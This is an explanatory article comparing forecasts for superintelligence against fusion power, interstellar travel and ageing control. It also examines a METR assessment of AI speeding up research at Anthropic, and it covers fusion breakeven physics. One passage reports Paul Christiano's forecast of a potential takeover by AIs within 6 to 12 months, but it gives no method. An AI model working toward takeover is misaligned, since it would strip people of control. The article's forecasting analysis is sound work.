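# Will superintelligence come before fusion power and interstellar travel? The forecasts and the record of technology prediction

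## What do the forecasts claim, and what would count as each milestone?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of them, at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but many forecasters expect one within a few years. That would put it ahead of fusion power stations, interstellar spacecraft and medicine that controls ageing, all of which people have awaited for much longer. Some forecasters also expect superintelligence to deliver all three soon after it arrives.

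Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI, holds the stronger view. She argues that a year or two after superhuman AI agents start inventing for themselves, they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI identifies two arguments in this passage. The first is that AIs will get much better very quickly once they do all the AI research, and the second is that enough of these AIs could then build almost anything within a couple of years. Epoch AI considers the first argument quite plausible. On the second, it points out that almost nobody has estimated how hard it would be to build, for example, a Dyson swarm (a vast number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output).

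The popular claim has three parts, which need different evidence. The first is that superintelligence will arrive by a certain year. The second is that it will arrive before other technologies, such as fusion power, whatever the years turn out to be. The third is that once superintelligence exists, the other technologies will follow fast.

A person can accept one of these claims without the others. For example, someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 and the first arrival at another star in 2300 accepts the order but rejects the early date. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think human-level AI may come within a decade, but they are not certain that superintelligence could cure ageing, upload human brains or build Dyson swarms. *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for the reverse order. One point in that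 discussion is that stars have run on fusion for 13.8 billion years, while nobody has observed artificial general intelligence in nature.

The claim that superintelligence would speed up fusion gives little support to the claim that superintelligence will come first. If superintelligence would produce working fusion plants in two years instead of twenty, the gap between the two milestones shrinks, but which comes first still depends on how far fusion gets without superintelligence.

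The consequence also need not hold equally for every technology. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 0.3% in November 2025. A month earlier, forecasters there gave a 65% chance that treatment for radical life extension would be widely available by the same deadline, according to a list beside Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021). Both questions belong to Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction, so the forecasts apply only if humanity survives.

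### The AI milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, but there is no agreement on a more precise definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI's founding charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work". Another definition scores AI on ten domains of human cognition, and on this measure GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

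The AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), mostly gave up on the word and wrote narrower tests. The forecasting group is best known for a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, and three of its milestones matter most:

- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In the group's model, a SAR needs judgement about which experiments to run equal to that of a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's top researcher. It gets 1% of the company's computing power for this, and must also be able to do all the coding on 5%.
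- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is whether, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it has to manage any tenth of them on half the country's AI computing power.
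- Superintelligence. The gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

"Twice the gap" is less exact than it sounds, because no real population contains anyone that far above the median to compare the machine with. For a superintelligent AI researcher, a version of the last milestone limited to research, the group measures the gaps in standard deviations. If the best human researcher is four above the median, the machine has to be twelve above it. Genewein and colleagues instead compare superintelligence with organisations. Their superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it does so perhaps ten times faster. Both standards are very high, but a system could plausibly meet one some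 time before the other.

The same forecasters can give different forecasts for different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a 10 November post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027, and gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

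Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the second milestone requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording doesn't seem to support this. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published a glossary that defines high-level machine intelligence as able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It counts labour as fully automated when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* that do the same, so deployment isn't required. Occupations consist of tasks, so an AI that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Much of the gap therefore probably reflects how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation".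 Sarma and colleagues also report that a change of framing can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even within one definition.

The US government uses the term more broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted that November. So a federal document about Super Intelligence may well concern an ordinary chatbot.

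### The rival milestones

"Before fusion" is just as loose. Fusion power comes from joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun, and a fusion programme has at least five rungs to climb:

1. Scientific breakeven. The reaction releases more energy than went into the fuel or plasma. Physicists write the ratio as Q, so this rung is Q above 1.
2. Engineering breakeven. A plant produces at least as much electricity as the whole plant consumes.
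3. First sale. A customer pays for fusion electricity.
4. Competitive plants. Fusion electricity sells at prices that match those of other sources.
5. A tenth of the world's energy.

Mature fusion power means the fourth rung together with a meaningful share of world supply, for which the fifth is a convenient marker.

A fusion plant can reach Q = 1 and still use far more electricity than it makes. In a hypothetical plant, the heaters draw 125 megawatts of electricity to put 50 megawatts of heat into the plasma, and the turbines turn 40% of the plant's heat into electricity. At Q = 1, the reaction adds another 50 megawatts of heat, so the turbines make 40 megawatts of electricity, less than a third of what the heaters use. The plant would need a Q of 5.25 to power the heaters, and a higher Q to also run the magnets, pumps and cooling.

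The last milestone is a matter of quantity. On the page with will_aldred's question, the median Metaculus forecast for humanity's energy consumption five years after AGI was 422,000 terawatt-hours. If that is a yearly figure, supplying a tenth of it would take about 4,800 one-gigawatt plants running continuously.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages of any AI milestone: the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it; people use it; and society changes. Forecasts of superintelligence are nearly always about the first stage, while "Fusion supplies a meaningful share of the world's energy" describes the third. The usual comparison therefore favors superintelligence by two stages. A fairer comparison would be between a superintelligence in a laboratory and a fusion plant that reaches engineering breakeven.

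Interstellar travel means sending a craft to another star. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, does not count, because its operators never aimed it at one. The milestones are the launch of a probe, its arrival, and the departure of a crew. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, so a probe that left in 2040 at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive in 2082, and Earth would receive its signal about four years later. At Voyager 1's speed, the trip would take more than 70,000 years. A forecast of a launch therefore means little unless it also gives a travel time. Some writers have something far more ambitious in mind. Epoch AI's example of a technology worth studying is a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of light speed.

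In biotechnology, the milestones are the control of ageing, cures for major diseases, and whole brain emulation. Forecasters often measure control of ageing by longevity escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy rises by at least one year per year. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected some country to reach it in May 2054. They expected lifespans to start growing by more than 0.75 years per year in June 2062, even though that looks like an easier target. The two questions were worded differently and probably drew different forecasters (142 for the first, 72 for the second), and neither date is reliable.

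The milestone "cures for major diseases" needs a list of diseases and a rule for whether a successful trial is enough or patients must be receiving the treatment. Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, faithful enough to think and behave as that brain would. Most people call it mind uploading when the brain is human.

### How to read a forecast

A serious forecast of a date spreads probability over many years. The published figure is most often the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of 15 April 2030 in a reading taken after 10 November 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, lists that question's criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test with judges who are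 trying to identify the machine.

A forecast's range shows how unsure the forecaster is. In a somewhat earlier 2026 reading, Metaculus had a median of November 2030 for the same event and a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The ends of such ranges are quartiles, so the forecasters together gave the event a one-in-four chance of coming before March 2028 and a one-in-four chance of coming after October 2036.

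The spread is also usually lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put a 10% chance on full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 10% date was five years before his median, and his 90% date was more than fifty years after it. (He has since moved to earlier dates.) In a forecast like this, the most likely year can come well before the median. This caused some confusion over *AI 2027* (2025), and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

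Other forecasts start with a year and give a probability for it. In the survey of AI researchers, some respondents named a year for a given probability, while others named a probability for a given year. Analysts can turn either kind of answer into a curve that shows the probability rising over time. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* puts the median expert's probability for the automation of all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 1% or less for 2048.

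Some probability should also go to "never", which is easy to overlook. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has no such option, so a forecaster who thinks AGI is impossible can only put probability beyond the last date on the scale. In early 2025, the question showed 1.7% on dates after 2199.

Median forecasts also can't simply be added together. In 2026, when Metaculus's median for the first general AI was November 2030, its median for "weakly general" AI was September 2027, and its median for the time from then to superintelligence was 28 months. Adding those two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first general AI. Different groups of forecasters answered the questions, and even for one person, the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

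For the same reason, two medians don't settle which event comes first. That takes a forecast of the order itself, and the answer can change completely with the milestone chosen. Fusion has already beaten AGI to scientific breakeven, which the National Ignition Facility in California passed in December 2022. The order was uncertain for fusion reactors, and in April 2025 the prediction market *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* stood at 56% for AGI. The most demanding milestone is for fusion to provide more than a tenth of the world's energy. Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024) had a forecast of 12% in early 2025. A world that reached that share before AGI would almost surely still have it five years after, so 12% is a ceiling on the chance that fusion gets there first, and the forecast implies at least an 88% chance that AGI does. By November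 2025 the ceiling had risen to 20%, but most of that presumably reflects plants built after AGI, since reaching a tenth before AGI would require building thousands of plants by then.

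## How soon do forecasters expect superintelligence, and why?

In November 2026, forecasters began to expect superintelligence sooner, mostly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the extra speed.

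Mainly because of that report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a new forecast five days later, on 10 November. If nobody deliberately slows development, they expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) probably in 2027 and see a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. TED-AI only has to match top experts, which is less than the group requires for superintelligence, so their odds of superintelligence before 2028 can be no higher than 35–65% and are presumably lower.

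### The spread of forecasts

Other readers of the METR report shifted their forecasts in the same direction, but not all as far. On 18 November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

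Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more alarming forecast that month. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. This forecast is hard to compare with the others because "potential" is not a probability, and a takeover depends on AIs' goals and people's safeguards as well as on AIs' capabilities. But it would be odd to expect a possible takeover in 2027 without also expecting very capable AI by then. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that people typically use "superintelligence" to mean AI that can do nearly everything better than you can, which is a looser test than the AI Futures Project's.

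One forecast for 2027 on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance of AGI, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The threshold for TED-AI is similar, since it must be able to do 95% of remote-work jobs, so most of the difference between 25% and 35–65% is real disagreement.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect slower progress still. Their median of April 2030 is for a general AI system that is probably easier to build than TED-AI. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave much later medians, 2047 and 2116. Because of when they answered, their dates can't reflect anything that happened at Anthropic in 2026, and they aren't a reply to METR.

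Karthik Tadepalli openly dissents in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), where by "superintelligence" he means TED-AI. He wrote on 22 November that people were updating too quickly. He had earlier published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, which makes him an unusually well-informed critic.

### How AI research could feed on itself

The early dates depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. When researchers at an AI company find a better algorithm, architecture or training method, they can train a more capable model with the same amount of computing power. They then use that model to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which helps them find the next improvement sooner. Once a company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the loop no longer needs humans.

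*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives rough numbers for each step. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted parts. She starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. A compute multiplier of 2, for example, is an improvement that has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

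Suppose effective compute starts to grow twice as fast while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. All of the extra growth then has to come from compute multipliers. If multipliers used to supply half of the growth, they now have to grow three times as fast, because total growth rises from two units to four and training compute still supplies only one. If they used to supply two-thirds, they have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2 to 3, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up.

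Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, and that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. On that assumption, the company would need four to nine times as much labour to find multipliers two to three times as fast with no extra experimental compute. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic needs about a tenfold boost today, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

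Cotra compares the tenfold boost to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Probably no amount of hiring would have achieved this. A team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done per hour as one person, because people have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others.

If the boost keeps growing as the models improve, progress speeds up again, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Each improvement makes the AI researchers better, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. Otherwise, the speed-up fades unless the company adds hardware. The loop operates inside data centres, so it would not by itself build power stations.

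### What METR measured

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

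The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reproduces METR's chart of AECI. Anthropic's score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR repeated the calculation under other assumptions, such as how difficult the benchmark questions are, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The first would probably mean that 1.9 is too high, but the second would not. METR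 would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Each year, Anthropic would make about four extra months of progress at its old pace if the figure were 1.3, and two extra years if it were 3.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. The faster trend is convincing only when unreleased models are included, and nobody outside Anthropic can test those without an invitation. There is some older support from public data, however. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and named reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer,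 as the cause. So the speed-up looks real, but at least the early part of it may have come from a new training method that humans invented.

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. It is confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

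Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most for the loop.

Two other pieces of evidence point in the same direction, though neither is strong. One is Anthropic's own estimate, given publicly in August, that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A factor of two matters because it is part of a formal threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The other is METR's *Review of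 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The other evidence is that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone at least doubled what a researcher gets done. He has to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

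### From an acceleration to a date

To turn METR's numbers into dates, Lifland and colleagues first isolate the part of the speed-up that AI caused. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. So they take it that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They then use six methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR arrives |
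|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as in the company's own graph | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | Each further point on the capability index adds an ever larger factor to the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
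| Staff reports | The boost that staff report to their own work keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity happens, and leads to superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The research-taste method depends least on the loop. It assumes that progress continues at its recent rate and that automation doesn't speed it up further, and it still gives 2027 as the date for a SAR. The two dates differ only in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The automation-level method also leaves out any speed-up from automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the same Anthropic data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly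 full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The date projected from the speed-up per index point depends on when the boost began. If staff reports are accurate, AI was already helping a good deal a year ago, and the trend reaches a SAR in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help before then, the whole boost appeared within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date moves up to July.

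The six methods share most of their data, so it is less reassuring that their dates fall within about a year and a half of each other. Nearly all of them extrapolate from something that Anthropic or its staff measured over the past year, and if that year was unusual, those methods will all be wrong together. In August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive, defined as when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It made three estimates, based respectively on the length of tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. Within three months, METR reported a speed-up that was very unlikely under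 their model.

Kokotajlo chose the most aggressive settings of the three authors, and with them the model's August version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

One way to respond to a result so unlikely under the model is to keep the model and discard every simulated future that doesn't match the result. This filtering produces the February 2027 date. But that date relies on the few simulations in which progress was already unusually fast, and the model may be wrong about why it is fast. The date also depends on what else the simulations are required to match. When the group kept only the futures that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted arrival moved later, because the speed-up then had to have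 grown more slowly. The group looked for the fault in its model and came to no strong conclusion.

The second response is to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR's findings would be ten times as likely if the 1.7-fold speed-up were real than if it were not. A forecaster who started at 4% should then end at about 29%, and would need evidence more than twice as strong to reach even odds. The real starting point was probably higher than 4%, since a model's output doesn't capture everything its authors believe, and METR also had evidence the public can't see. Still, the AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on METR's being right about the speed-up ("if they're right"), so a reader who is less sure of that should have later dates.

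The simplest of the August calculations shows how much depends on one hard-to-measure number. It takes the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo's median settings were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the starting speed-up were 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April, the same sum would give September 2027. And if it were 1.04, the low end of what METR found in an experiment with programmers, it would give spring 2030. (METR thinks that its experiment understated the effect, since people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.)

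The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than they had expected. In August his median was November 2027, with a 10% chance of January 2027 or earlier and a 10% chance of April 2030 or later. Brendan Halstead's median was then January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with Lifland giving a 10% chance of 2070 or later. The three agreed on this question in November, though their medians had been more than two years apart in August.

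All of these 2026 revisions moved the forecasts earlier. A forecaster who has taken in the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, so a run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the earlier revisions were too small. Mowshowitz makes roughly this complaint about the whole field, and says that people could have made much of the November update months earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. By February, however, the group had found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). It later raised this figure to about 75%. The November claim to be five months ahead of the scenario concerns only how much AI speeds up research, so both statements can be true.

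### Would automated research lead to superintelligence?

In the first objection, Tadepalli accepts everything METR found about whether AI is automating AI research at one company. In the AI Futures Project's model, more AI research leads from a SAR to TED-AI, so faster research brings both closer. People who expect superintelligence late usually dispute that step. They think an AI could be superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to become superhuman at, say, running a company or negotiating a treaty, where it takes a long time to find out whether a decision was good. METR's findings are about AI research, so they give these people no reason to expect superintelligence sooner.

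The objection is valid but limited, and METR's own measure strengthens it. AECI consists mostly of well-specified tasks whose answers a computer or an examiner can check, and METR is unsure how far progress on these tasks carries over to broader abilities. AI research is partly this kind of work, since researchers can often measure whether a new method improved the model.

The usual reply is that a SAR would work out how AIs can learn from scarce data and slow feedback. Humans can learn this way, so the research problem has a solution, but nobody has measured how long a SAR would need to find it. Mowshowitz expects that a company with a SAR would use it to build better AIs and so get to TED-AI quickly. A forecast of a SAR some time in 2027 and about even odds of TED-AI before 2028 leaves only months for that step. The short gap is an assumption about how AIs would build better AIs, not an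 extrapolation from METR's observations. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck of this kind generally plausible but has not made up his mind.

### Is AI labour really the cause?

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. He expects that experimental compute also grew faster than before, because a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend multiplies overall progress by 1.24 with no change in AI's contribution. Cotra's simpler formula gives 1.2 to 1.3.

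He also questions the size of the boost to labour. The figure of 12 that Cotra found encouraging came from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their own work. Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious 7. He has since worked out that if AI makes every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its AI models. He doubts that the researchers would agree with either comparison.

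The 98% comes from converting speed into headcount. Under his assumptions, a team has to be four times as large to work twice as fast, so working seven times as fast is worth 49 times the headcount, and a company could give up 48 of every 49 people. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. By Tadepalli's estimate, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, which by the same reasoning implies a speed boost of only about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2, already a useful assistant, contributes, so he expects the true boost to be higher, but not by much.

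In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and added that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR treats the Slack polls as very loose evidence. Lifland and colleagues responded to this worry in August, arguing that if staff always exaggerate by a similar factor, the trend is still informative even though the level is wrong. Anthropic's staff had reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The argument fails if exaggeration grows with enthusiasm, which seems quite possible.

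Cotra's formula can test whether Tadepalli's two arguments are enough to explain the acceleration. If AI raises labour 1.3-fold and experimental compute is at twice its trend, discovery runs about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9, but it matches the 1.4 that METR got with all developers' models included. For the pace of progress to double with so little help from AI, Anthropic's experimental compute would have to be around five to seven times its trend. The sceptical case therefore holds only if the acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate, or if AI helps a good deal more than OpenAI's survey suggests.

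The research-taste extrapolation to the date of a SAR assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. But if more chips caused it, the pace will hold only as long as Anthropic can keep adding them faster than before, while a boost from AI would grow by itself as the models improve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

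### The evidence from Google DeepMind

If the loop is as strong as METR's estimate implies, other leading companies should show signs of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is the clearest contrary evidence. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

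By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), the term covered AI helping researchers to design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

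Both statements may be accurate. A lab can use AI for much of its work, and release models sooner because of it, while its overall rate of progress stays on trend. The later models may also have benefited from tools that the October report was too early to cover. But the executive's remark to a newspaper included no figures, and the executive had products to promote, so the remark is weaker evidence than the technical report's explicit finding. Until Google publishes a new measurement, the October finding is the better evidence of its rate of progress.

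Tadepalli also argues that if AI help were decisive, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He and other observers had believed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to extend their lead, but the Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks. Kavukcuoglu's interview a week later offers a possible answer, which is that DeepMind's own AI may have been good enough to help it catch up. Google also has a great deal of computing power, which could hide the effect of weaker AI help. The episode is better evidence against one company gaining a runaway lead than against the loop itself, since several companies could accelerate together.

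### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The AI Futures Project forecasts how fast AI could advance if companies went as fast as they technically can. Companies may go slower, and the project's forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause. The funder Macroscopic Ventures therefore asked a panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre how likely governments or companies are to hold TED-AI back. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, 8 December 2026) reports that the panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, will delay TED-AI by a year or more.

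Oscar combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's dates and found that the median for TED-AI becomes seven to nine months later. That would move the project's median from near the end of 2027 to roughly the third quarter of 2028. His calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely on every timeline. But a very fast advance would leave legislators less time to act and also frighten them more, and it's unclear which effect would be larger.

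## How far away is mature fusion power?

Even if a deliberate slowdown delayed TED-AI until autumn 2028, TED-AI would still arrive before every planned fusion power plant, with one doubtful exception. Physicists have shown that fusion can release more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. But nobody has built a fusion machine that makes more electricity than it uses, and a plant that sells power at a competitive price would also need several parts that exist only in designs and small experiments.

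### What a plant has to do

Most projects plan to burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because that mixture fuses most easily. It still has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and would cool at once if it touched a wall, so the most common machine, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold it inside a doughnut-shaped vessel. The main alternative uses lasers to squeeze a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that the fuel burns before it flies apart.

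Magnetic machines can confine a plasma for many minutes. The French tokamak WEST held one for 22 minutes in February 2025, in a control experiment that produced no useful fusion. But no magnetic machine has reached a Q of 1. The closest was the Joint European Torus in England, which reached 0.67 in 1997.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is the only facility to have passed scientific breakeven. In December 2022, its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), the 192 lasers consumed about 422 megajoules of electricity, or 134 times the energy the fuel released. A plant with similar lasers that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would need a gain of about 500 just to power them. This overstates the problem, because NIF's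 lasers are old and nobody chose them for efficiency. With lasers that turned a tenth of their electricity into light, a gain of about 24 would be enough. NIF had reached a gain of about 4 by April 2025. A laser plant would also have to fire around ten times a second, while NIF needs hours between full-power shots.

The largest magnetic project won't reach engineering breakeven either. ITER, which 35 nations are building in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of plasma heating, a Q of 10. World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026) adds that it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. ITER has no turbines, but 40%-efficient ones would generate about 220 megawatts, less than the 300 it may need.

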